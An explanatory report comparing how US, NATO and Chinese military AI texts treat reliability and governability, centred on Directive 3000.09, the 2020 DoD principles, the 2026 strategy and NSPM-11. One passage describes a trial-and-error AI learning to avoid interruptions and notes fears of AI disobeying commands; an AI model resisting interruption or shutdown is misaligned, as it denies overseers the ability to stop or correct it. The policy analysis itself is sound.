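# Reliability and governability in the military AI principles of the United States, NATO and China

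## What do reliability and governability mean for a military AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognize objects in images, guide drones, sift intelligence and suggest targets. Their governments have published principles for these systems, which commonly require that a system work as intended and that people be able to stop it when it does not. The United States and NATO call the first requirement reliability and the second governability. Chinese texts usually use the word *kekong*, "controllable", which has a wider range of meanings.

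Most of the texts are only a few years old. The US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and reissued the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. NATO set out six Principles of Responsible Use in its 2021 AI strategy and repeated them in its revised strategy of July 2024. China's government wrote in its 2019 defense white paper that "intelligentized" warfare, meaning warfare built around AI, was approaching. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on regulating military uses of AI to United Nations arms talks in Geneva. The newest of the main texts is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*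 (2026) of 5 June 2026, in which President Donald Trump required reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI across the national security agencies. Trump also gave the Defense Department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, but the 2023 version was still the latest public one in early December.

Reliability is a shared interest between rival states only if they value it similarly enough and each gains enough from the other's reliability. A country can want dependable missiles for itself and still want its enemy's to misfire. The similar wording of the principles suggests that the United States, its allies and China all want military AI that works as intended and stays under control, and so might be able to cooperate on reliability. Whether they share that interest depends first on what "reliability" and "governability" mean.

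### The terms

Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under stated conditions. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 uses almost exactly this definition, which closely follows an international technical standard that NIST, the US government's standards institute, quotes in its guidance on AI risk. The standard also specifies a time interval, which the memorandum leaves out. The conditions matter because camera software may meet its requirement over desert at noon and miss it over snow at dusk. A claim that a system is reliable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where, when and against what.

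Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing when conditions differ from those its designers planned for. A system can be both reliable and brittle if it performs well under its stated conditions but fails when they change slightly. This brittleness matters in war because the enemy tries to change the conditions with decoys, camouflage, jamming and false signals.

The United States and NATO use "governability" to mean that people can detect unintended behavior in a system and disengage or deactivate it. NSPM-11 uses a similar term, controllability, for the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Controllability is a little broader, because correction might mean retraining a model or narrowing its task, but it is less definite about the power to stop the system. The memorandum's fourth term, steerability, refers to shaping a system's internal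 behavior toward chosen objectives.

Engineers have no settled equivalent for governability. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compared the Defense Department's principles with NIST's vocabulary. It matched "reliable" with NIST's "reliability", but the closest match it proposed for "governable" was "safe". The match is loose because an off switch helps make a system safe, but a system with an excellent off switch can still be dangerous.

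Reliability and governability are easy to confuse with accuracy, lawfulness and lethality. Laboratory accuracy is the share of right answers a program gives on a set of test cases, whereas a weapon's reliability also depends on its sensor, radio, battery, screen and crew. Lawfulness is a separate principle on NATO's list. A program may reliably identify military ambulances, but the law of war protects them, so a strike on one could be a crime. Lethality is a system's power to kill. Even a program that forecasts demand for spare parts can be unreliable, while a very lethal missile can be reliable. Reliability also differs from harmlessness, because a weapon that never fires makes no wrongful strikes but fails at its task.

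### A recognizer and 10,000 vehicles

Suppose a drone carries a recognizer, a program that examines camera images and flags military vehicles. It finds 95% of the military vehicles it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. (These are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic; no real system lies behind them.)

The drone scans 10,000 vehicles on the roads of a district, and 100 of them are military. The recognizer flags 95 of those. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, or 99, so more than half of its 194 flags are wrong. If the same drone scans 10,000 vehicles in an area behind the front where half are military, it gives 4,750 correct flags and 50 wrong ones.

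| Military vehicles among 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Military vehicles missed | Share of flags that are right | Share of all vehicles judged rightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 5 | 49% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 250 | 99% | 97% |

The software is the same in both places, but the mix of vehicles differs. If a share *p* of the vehicles is military, the share of flags that are correct is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)). This share falls quickly as military vehicles become rare, because even a small error rate produces many false flags when there are many civilian vehicles.

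The last column shows what a laboratory might report as accuracy, which is a misleading measure here. Accuracy is higher on the district's roads, where about half the flags are false, than behind the front, where nearly all are correct. A program that never flagged anything would also score 99% on the district's roads.

Whether the recognizer is reliable depends on the requirement and the conditions. If a commander requires at least nine flags in ten to be right, the recognizer passes wherever roughly 9% or more of the vehicles are military and fails elsewhere. A specification that omitted this limit would be misleading. If the commander instead requires that no more than 50 military vehicles be missed, the results reverse, and the recognizer passes on the roads, where it misses 5, but fails behind the front, where it misses 250.

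So far the system's two error rates have held steady. Snow or a new paint scheme might raise the rate of wrong flags from 1% to 3%, and the system would then wrongly flag 297 vehicles in the district instead of 99. That would be a failure of robustness, which nobody could have predicted from the mix of vehicles, however carefully they studied it.

An operator with time to check each flag before anyone acts on it might catch two thirds of the 99 wrong flags on the district's roads and reject none of the right ones. That would leave 33 wrong flags and 95 correct ones, so about three quarters of what gets through would be right. The recognizer would be no better than before, since it would still raise 99 wrong flags, but the operator would stop 66 of them from doing harm. The 5 vehicles it missed would stay missed, because the operator sees only flags.

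Governability limits harm in this way without improving the recognizer, but the effect depends on the operator and the display. An operator with 194 flags to judge in ten minutes might catch far fewer than two thirds of the wrong ones. The operator could also notice the run of false alarms and switch the recognizer off. Switching it off halfway through the scan would avoid about 50 more wrong flags but lose about 47 right ones.

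### Weapons, advice and trials

How much control an operator keeps depends on the kind of system. The Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons also choose their own targets, but a person can step in and stop the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. If the recognizer sat in an autonomous weapon with no other safeguard, each of its 99 wrong flags could become an attack on a civilian vehicle, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon would only suggest those targets to an operator.

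The labels "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" describe how a force uses a weapon as much as what the weapon can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that the Altius drones of the US company Anduril can carry out a whole mission alone. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each engagement, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in use. Israel's Harpy drone could already detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s.

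AI decision-support software combines sensor feeds, ranks possible targets or proposes plans, but it does not fire weapons and leaves the decision to a commander. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting. Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should treat such software as a weapon system once it can select and engage targets without an operator. This argument has merit because the directive's own test depends on who selects the target, regardless of what the selecting machine is made of.

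Reliability and governability apply to decision support however that argument is resolved. NATO wrote its principles for all types of AI application. Governability is hard to assess here, though. An officer can always ignore a recommendation, so the software looks easy to control, but its errors can still cause deaths if busy officers stop questioning it.

A military finds out whether its systems work through test and evaluation, the trials and analysis it carries out before and after fielding them. Developmental testing takes place alongside the engineering, while operational testing examines how the system works under realistic conditions. The Defense Department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has set procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems since December 2024. The department's testing office acknowledges on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial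 Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. The result holds only for the conditions they sampled, and a software update can make new tests necessary. Testers who tried the recognizer on parade-ground photographs would learn little about how it performs on those district roads.

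### Why commanders want both, and where the two conflict

Commanders have practical reasons to want reliable weapons, whatever their moral outlook. Unreliable weapons waste ammunition, wreck plans that depend on them and sometimes hit the commander's own troops. Governability is equally practical because it lets a commander call a weapon back when orders change, a truce takes effect, friendly units move into the target area or the enemy discovers how to fool a sensor. A commander who cannot do this has lost control of part of the operation.

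The two properties conflict over the radio link. Most drones need a continuous connection to an operator, which CSIS calls the tether. Jamming, hills or distance can cut it, and most drones then crash or drift off course. Putting enough AI on board lets the drone finish the job alone. Ukraine did some of this in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups, but that each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the signal.

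Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find, select and strike a target with no operator involved. How well it does so is uncertain. In the same paper, CSIS says both that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, with Russia the closest, and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Whatever the V2U's real abilities, a weapon that works without a link to its operator is more reliable under jamming but harder to recall, because an order to stop would have to travel over the link that the jamming has cut.

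Designers can reduce this conflict by confining a weapon to a set area and time, or by having it break off its attack when it cannot stay within its limits. These rules move human control to the moment before launch, which helps with foreseeable problems but not with a truce that begins while the weapon is in the air. A weapon that shuts down whenever its readings look abnormal will also sometimes do so needlessly, and an enemy may learn how to trigger the shutdown. If a recall channel stays open for the operator, hackers can attack it.

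It therefore matters who can switch a system off. In NSPM-11 the White House asks for AI that people can monitor and correct, and in the same paragraph tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system on which US forces depend. The memorandum is meant to keep control with the chain of command and deny it to others, including the firm that built the system.

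## What do the US military's AI principles promise?

The Defense Department took its AI principles from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers then chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. After a year of hearings and interviews, the board recommended in October 2019 that the department's AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted all five principles in February 2020, with their names unchanged but their definitions reworded. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) says on its page *Responsible AI* that no other military had adopted such principles before.

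### From the board's draft to Esper's principles

The board's "governable" principle called for systems that could detect and avoid "unintended harm or disruption". It also wanted a way to shut down any system in service that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior", and the shutdown could be "human or automated". The adopted text, printed in the Defense Department's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, calls for the ability to detect and avoid "unintended consequences" and to disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended behavior".

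The loss of "escalatory" matters most for relations between rival states. In its supporting document, *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board worried that AI systems on two sides might react to each other too quickly for leaders to find a way out. It pointed to stock exchanges, where circuit breakers halt trading once prices cross a set threshold. A military equivalent might cap the force a system can use or separate AI cyber systems from one another. The adopted principle still covers unintended escalation as a form of unintended behavior, but it no longer names it, even though both sides have reason to fear it.

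Esper's version also leaves out "human or automated". This did not remove a guarantee that a person could shut a system down, because the board's "or" meant that an automatic cut-out alone would have satisfied the draft, as it would satisfy the final text. In a footnote, the board considered whether the department should build AI systems that people can disable completely. It chose not to require this because the department may already use non-AI systems, such as artillery shells, that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and a stricter standard for AI could constrain it. In the same footnote, the board conceded that worries about AI learning to disobey commands are "not unreasonable".

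Replacing "harm or disruption" with "consequences" made the duty wider and vaguer, because "consequences" has no clear limit. The board had explained that harm could include damage to the department's own infrastructure or to its ability to make decisions, which gives testers specific kinds of damage to check for.

The department also made the wording firmer, changing the board's statement that systems "should" have these properties to say that they "will". But it narrowed the "responsible" principle. The board wanted human beings to answer for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI systems, and the department dropped outcomes. It gave no reasons for the edits when it announced the principles.

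### What "reliable" leaves unmeasured

The reliability principle begins with "explicit, well-defined uses". The board had asked for a well-defined domain of use, which is closer to the engineers' "stated conditions" because a domain includes the setting as well as the purpose. "Flag military vehicles from the air" is a well-defined use, but it would still permit flying the recognizer described earlier over the district's roads, where more than half its flags were wrong. The principle does not specify how narrow a use must be, and a program manager has a reason to define it broadly, since that allows more missions.

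The department must test and assure a system's safety, security and effectiveness within those uses. Assurance is the argument, based on tests and other evidence, that a system is fit for its job. The department replaced the board's word "robustness" with "effectiveness", which need not cover how well a system performs when conditions change.

The principle also sets no threshold for reliability, whether a maximum error rate, a level of statistical confidence or a comparison with the people who did the job before. The board recognized this gap and recommended that the department look for suitable benchmarks, including some that measure AI against human performance. It also thought that the amount of assurance should depend on the stakes, with perhaps none needed where no life, well-being or property is at risk. A single threshold for every military AI system would therefore make little sense,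 but the principle doesn't set different thresholds for different stakes either.

Testing must continue across a system's whole life cycle. For a conventional missile, this largely means checking for wear, but AI software also changes when developers retrain it, and some systems keep learning in service. The board warned that established test methods were insufficient for such systems, partly because testers may struggle to define their domain of use. Software that makes predictions is also difficult to test because there may be no known right answer to check its output against. When several AI systems feed their output to one another, the board thought adequate testing of the combination "may in fact be impossible". The principle does not specify how often to retest or how large an update must be before earlier results no longer apply.

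### What "governable" leaves unmeasured

Detecting unintended consequences requires first settling which consequences are intended. The adopted wording also leaves it unclear whether the machine or its operators should do the detecting. The board expected a lot of the machine, at least in risky work. It wrote that AI systems "need to know when they do not know something" and must detect when they leave their intended domain, and that they might then have to ask a person for guidance or halt. This is demanding because AI can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. For example, a recognizer trained without images of snow may give a snow-covered tractor a high score as a tank. A failure detector makes errors too, and the principle does not specify what share of failures it must catch or how many false alarms it may raise.

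How well deactivation works depends on how quickly it happens. A drone flying at 30 meters a second covers 600 meters if its operator takes 20 seconds to notice a fault, decide what to do and send an order. Neither the draft nor the final principle sets a time limit or a required success rate for such orders. They also don't specify what a system should do once the order arrives, though an aircraft can't simply stop like a program that sorts documents, because it has to come down somewhere.

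A system that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions if they reduce its reward. The board cited research by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on methods that let a system learn the best behavior despite interruptions, but still called safe interruption "no easy task".

The board also concluded that the department should not use a system if deploying it to its full extent may lead to unintended harmful outcomes. The department left this out of the adopted principle, which requires the ability to stop a misbehaving system but does not forbid fielding one.

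In May 2021 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued a memorandum, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021), that reaffirmed all five principles and applied them to AI of any scale, in combat or in the office. It added six "tenets" for carrying them out, on governance, the trust of troops, acquisition, requirements, outside partnerships and the workforce. The tenet on trust comes closest to measurement. It calls for real-time monitoring, confidence metrics for algorithms and user feedback, but sets no thresholds. Hicks gave a council of officials 150 days to write a final plan, which came out about eight months late, in June 2022. The plan contained 64 lines of effort, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

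### Did the 2026 strategy rescind the principles?

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and headed the section on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He ruled out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

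AI companies commonly publish policies restricting how customers use their models. Under the new term, a supplier could not use such a policy to prohibit any lawful use by the department. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) predicted tension with common commercial safety guardrails and suggested that companies might need separate products for the military. The department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic was over such usage limits.

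A contract term allowing "any lawful use" can coexist with the 2020 demand for "well-defined uses", though the two seem to conflict. The contract sets the outer limit of what the department may do with a model, while the principle obliges the department to specify a use within that limit and test the model for it. But a supplier may forbid a use either because it objects to the use or because it knows its model does the job badly. The contract term overrides both kinds of refusal, so the department has to rely on its own testing to identify a model that is unsuited to a lawful mission.

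Hegseth's other orders put pressure on that testing. He listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. He wanted the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release, which leaves testers little time to repeat their trials for each new model. He also asked for metrics on deployment speed, usage and mission effect, but did not ask for error rates, although these might count toward mission effect.

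Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how well a system pursues the goals its makers intend, and if Hegseth meant that, he was accepting some unintended behavior to move faster. He may instead have meant agreement among government offices. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes a speech that month in which he used nearly the same phrase and complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years".

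None of this rescinds the 2020 principles, which Hegseth did not mention. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy leaves the department's earlier policy on human control formally in place. The article calls that policy "meaningful human control", but the department's own phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which US diplomats defended in 2016 because the right level varies from weapon to weapon. But Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy, so the office has grounds to amend the principles.

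The evidence since then suggests that the principles remain in force. In October 2026 GAO still described responsible AI as the approach that puts the ethical principles into effect. NPR reports that the department agreed with GAO's recommendations to clarify who does what on responsible AI and to address a staff shortage. It would be unlikely to agree if it had abandoned the policy. Its 2020 announcement is now in a historical collection on its website, under a notice that some of the contents may be outdated. The notice is weak evidence of repeal, because a six-year-old press release might carry one anyway.

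The principles have little protection, however. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the 2021 tenets were "a memo" and "not a department instruction". The principles also rest on a secretary's memorandum, so a later secretary can replace them. The Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive them for a particular program. On 8 June 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would give the principles the force of law for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It would apply the version in effect on 1 January 2025, before Trump returned to office, and require 30 days' public notice of any revision.

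The principles are therefore still official guidance, but they have lost their sponsor, and Hegseth's strategy gives program managers no reason to slow down to follow them.

### What NSPM-11 added

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 restored some of the terms that Hegseth had left out. In the memorandum's section on assurance, the White House told the national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The table compares the memorandum's definitions and its rule on outsiders with the two earlier texts.

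| | Board's draft, 2019 | Adopted principles, 2020 | NSPM-11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the system must work | Within a well-defined domain of use | Within well-defined uses | Under given conditions (reliability) and outside the intended ones (robustness) |
| What to watch for | Unintended harm or disruption | Unintended consequences | The system's operation and outcomes (controllability) |
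| Remedy | Human or automated shutdown | Ability to disengage or deactivate | Corrective action as needed (controllability) |
| Shaping the system's objectives | No separate requirement | No separate requirement | Ability to shape internal behavior toward given objectives (steerability) |
| Outsiders' power to disable it | Covered only by security testing | Covered only by security testing | Forbidden to companies and adversaries |

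The 2026 definition restores robustness in a demanding form. The 2020 principle calls for testing within defined uses, whereas the 2026 definition extends to performance outside the intended operating conditions. But it calls only for "a level of performance", without specifying the level. NSPM-11 is weaker than the 2020 principle on stopping a system, because corrective action need not include a shutdown. The word "designed" also weakens the commitment somewhat, since a system designed to be reliable can still turn out to be unreliable.

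Trump gave the Defense Department and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. He also asked for plans for a national security AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The methods may be classified, in which case outsiders will not learn what "reliable" means in numbers.

### Stopping the machine and keeping access to it

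NSPM-11 is most specific about interference by outsiders. It bans letting a company or adversary disable, degrade or block the use of a system on which US forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must enforce the ban "through contractual clauses or other means". On a strict reading, the ban covers the ability to interfere, so a supplier's promise never to use a remote off switch would not be enough.

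Reliability is a good argument for this rule. A system that its supplier can turn off in the middle of a mission may fail to perform as required, however good the software is. An enemy might also gain control of the supplier's off switch. But suppose the firm that built the recognizer discovers that snow triples its false alarms. Under the rule, the firm should be unable to suspend the program by itself, and it may need approval before it can send a fix. The unit in the field can still switch the program off, but only if someone tells it about the fault. The memorandum's public text does not require the firm to report faults. It defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting and repairing malfunctions, but never uses the term. A classified annex, which Trump also ordered, might address this.

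The main concern about control has therefore shifted. The board worried mainly about machines doing things nobody intended, and wanted a way to stop them. Hegseth and Trump have paid more attention to the risk that someone outside the chain of command could withhold a working machine. The two aims are compatible, since a military can have sole authority to shut a machine down and still use that authority when the machine does something unintended.

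However, enforcement favors access over reliability. Trump told agency heads to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) highlighted this instruction for suppliers. Reliability is among those policies, so the threat extends in principle to companies whose products keep failing. But an agency will struggle to prove that a product is unreliable without a pass mark for reliability, while it can easily prove that a company blocked access.

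Critics say the memorandum removes safeguards. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Trump also rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject, NSM-25, and its associated guidance, and gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy, so the old guidance lapsed before its replacement was due.

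The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that the memorandum speeds up adoption while ensuring responsible use and keeping systems robust, steerable and controllable. The definitions partly support this, since the 2026 wording is about as demanding as the 2020 wording on reliability and more demanding on robustness.

EPIC's complaint is largely about rights, which a perfectly reliable surveillance system could still violate, so the critics and the administration can both be partly right. The more serious loss for reliability came in January, when Hegseth overrode suppliers' limits on use and let officials waive tests that no statute requires. New definitions do not make up for that unless somebody has the time and authority to test systems against them. Directive 3000.09 contains the detailed requirements for autonomous weapons.

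## What must an autonomous weapon prove under the US autonomy directive?

Directive 3000.09 turns broad promises about reliability and control into steps that a weapons program must complete before troops can use the weapon. It reprints the five AI principles of 2020 and requires the AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. The principles therefore apply to these weapons through a standing directive as well as a secretary's memorandum, although the Defense Department can rewrite either.

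Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed the first version of the directive on 21 November 2012. Its guidelines aimed to minimize failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", as the Federation of American Scientists reported soon afterwards. It listed human error, faulty code and enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes. Neither that version nor the current one bans autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports of a ban.

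Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. He attributed its timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

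The clearest additions to the directive concern AI. The department incorporated its 2020 AI principles and gave the CDAO a role in setting test requirements. An official quoted by Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, expected AI to play a growing role in weapons but noted that some autonomous weapons would not use it. The department also shortened "human operator" to "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, but the meaning is unchanged because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

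### What the tests have to show

The tests exist mainly to prevent unintended engagements. The Defense Department defines these as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets of US operations. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A strike on the wrong vehicle is therefore an unintended engagement, but a strike on the right vehicle that kills bystanders is one only if the deaths exceed those limits.

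A program starts with verification, which checks that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification suits the job. Realistic developmental and operational tests must then give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For the recognizer described earlier, this would mean letting a mock enemy repaint its trucks, park them under nets and put out inflatable tanks.

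The department makes this test stricter by defining failure broadly. Failure includes any inability to perform as intended, and its listed causes include jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A drone that attacks an inflatable tank has therefore failed even if its code ran correctly. The directive thus requires robustness, which the department had left out of its 2020 reliability principle. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behavior, such as two drones repeatedly swerving to avoid each other. But they judge the AI's robustness "according to design requirements", so a program with lax requirements faces an easier test.

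The weapon must also complete its attack within the period, area and other constraints that its commander intended. If it can't, it must either break off or get further input from an operator. A jammed weapon cannot get that input, so it must break off once it can no longer stay within its limits, but it need not do so merely because it has lost its radio link. If a truce begins while the weapon is in flight, the limits only cap the harm. A weapon with a 40-minute limit could violate the truce for up to 40 minutes.

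Designers must protect hardware and software with anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity suited to the harm an unauthorized person could do, and testers must repeat their cyber tests as the design develops. An enemy who captures a drone may learn how to fool the rest of the fleet, and one who breaks into the control system could choose the drones' targets.

The operator's interface must make clear which actions the person performs and which the machine performs, report the system's status, and give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions. These requirements do not guarantee that an operator can recall a weapon, since a drone may be out of radio range. Only an operator-supervised autonomous weapon must, by definition, let a person end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The governability principle does not require that a person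 be able to do this, because an automatic cut-out would satisfy it.

Testing resumes whenever the system changes. The department calls a system's status, such as searching, tracking or attacking, its "operating state". A new state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. For example, a software update might let a drone go straight from tracking to attacking, when it used to pause for an operator. Neither state is new, but removing the pause changes the weapon enough that it may need that full test. The service that owns the system must also watch for changes in the system's surroundings, because snow can make recognition software less reliable even if its code has not changed.

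Officials also want proof that engineers can reprogram the AI quickly when it misbehaves. Working quickly makes thorough retesting harder, because testers cannot repeat thousands of field trials each time the enemy changes its paint. The directive encourages simulation and other automated tools for this reason, but these only help if simulated conditions, such as snow, resemble real ones.

The directive sets no numerical standard for any of these requirements. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but does not specify any. It explains that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and does not mean never firing. This is sensible, but it leaves officials to decide how many unintended engagements to accept for each weapon.

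### Who has to sign

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior US military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The first review covers the design, a preliminary legal opinion and the test plans. By the second review, the tests and legal review must be complete and a monitoring system must be in place.

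| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no intended autonomous mode | Exempt |
| Operator-supervised weapon defending a base or crewed platform against sudden or mass attack, used only against equipment | Exempt |
| Operator-supervised weapon defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, used only against equipment | Exempt |
| Autonomous weapon using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming | Exempt |
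| Any other autonomous weapon | Before development and before fielding |
| Approved autonomous weapon with substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures | Both reviews again |

The defensive exemptions suit weapons such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot. They can also apply to weapons that fire on crewed enemy equipment. An exempt weapon must still pass the tests, and its program must document why it needs no review.

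The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how a force intends to use them. A drone that can complete a whole mission alone can avoid the review if an operator has to approve each attack. Removing that approval might take only a few minutes of programming, but a combatant commander may not do it without going back to the three officials. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz told reporters that the directive also does not cover the early science and technology phase, which then included the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft. But "fielding" includes any operational use, even of a prototype, so a combat unit may not use an unreviewed autonomous weapon that a laboratory has built.

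In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgency or set an end date for a waiver. A waiver formally removes only the senior review, so the testing rules still apply, but without that review the three officials would not check that the tests took place. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may offer a way around the tests themselves, since the directive is department policy, not statute.

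Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is, because they don't know whether it has approved several weapons in secret or none at all. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress should know more, because laws listed by the Congressional Research Service require the department to explain any change to the directive to the defense committees within 30 days, to report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of any waiver. Just Security infers from the directive that the US military does not currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no report that it has deployed any. But the department has not said so itself.

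### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's overarching requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define that phrase. The Congressional Research Service explains it as broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive does not require a person to steer the weapon or approve each shot. An officer who studies an area, checks that no civilians are there and sends an autonomous weapon into it for ten minutes could satisfy the requirement without seeing any of the targets.

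Critics object that nobody can enforce the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" without a definition. Just Security attributes much of the confusion about US policy to this phrase. The US government left the phrase open on purpose, as its diplomats said in 2016. In a 2018 paper for the UN arms talks, the government added that the appropriate level can differ even between functions within one weapon.

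The government is right that no single level of human judgment would work in every situation. A crew defending its ship against twenty missiles can't examine each one, while a crew hunting a parked truck has time to check its target. The department could still have set minimum requirements, such as what an operator must know about the target area before launch or how many weapons one person may supervise. Without them, the three reviewers can rely only on their own sense of what is appropriate when deciding whether to fail a weapon.

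The vagueness also lets officials describe the policy as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". People in the field use "in the loop" for weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. The directive also covers weapons that choose their own targets, and the senior review exists to decide whether the military may have them.

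### A tank formation that scatters

Just Security uses a case to test the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that its reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation counts as a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous when it takes off. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the question is whether the drones may search for them.

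That depends on whether anyone has kept track of the tanks. If the reconnaissance aircraft has followed each one since the formation broke up, and passes its position to a drone, the drones are still attacking the ten tanks the operator chose. But if everyone has lost sight of them, the drones can only look for vehicles that resemble those tanks. They would then be choosing from a type of vehicle, which is not a specific target group, and the swarm would be acting as an autonomous weapon without the approval such a weapon needs.

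A tank driving at 30 kilometers an hour covers 10 kilometers in 20 minutes, so if the tanks scattered as soon as the aircraft lost them, they could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometers. Suppose the circle contains ten tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. The recognizer described earlier, which finds 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones, would on average flag 9.5 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles. Against the original formation on an empty plain, it would have flagged the same 9.5 tanks and nothing else. The weapon becomes unreliable when the tanks scatter, even though neither the software nor the tanks have changed.

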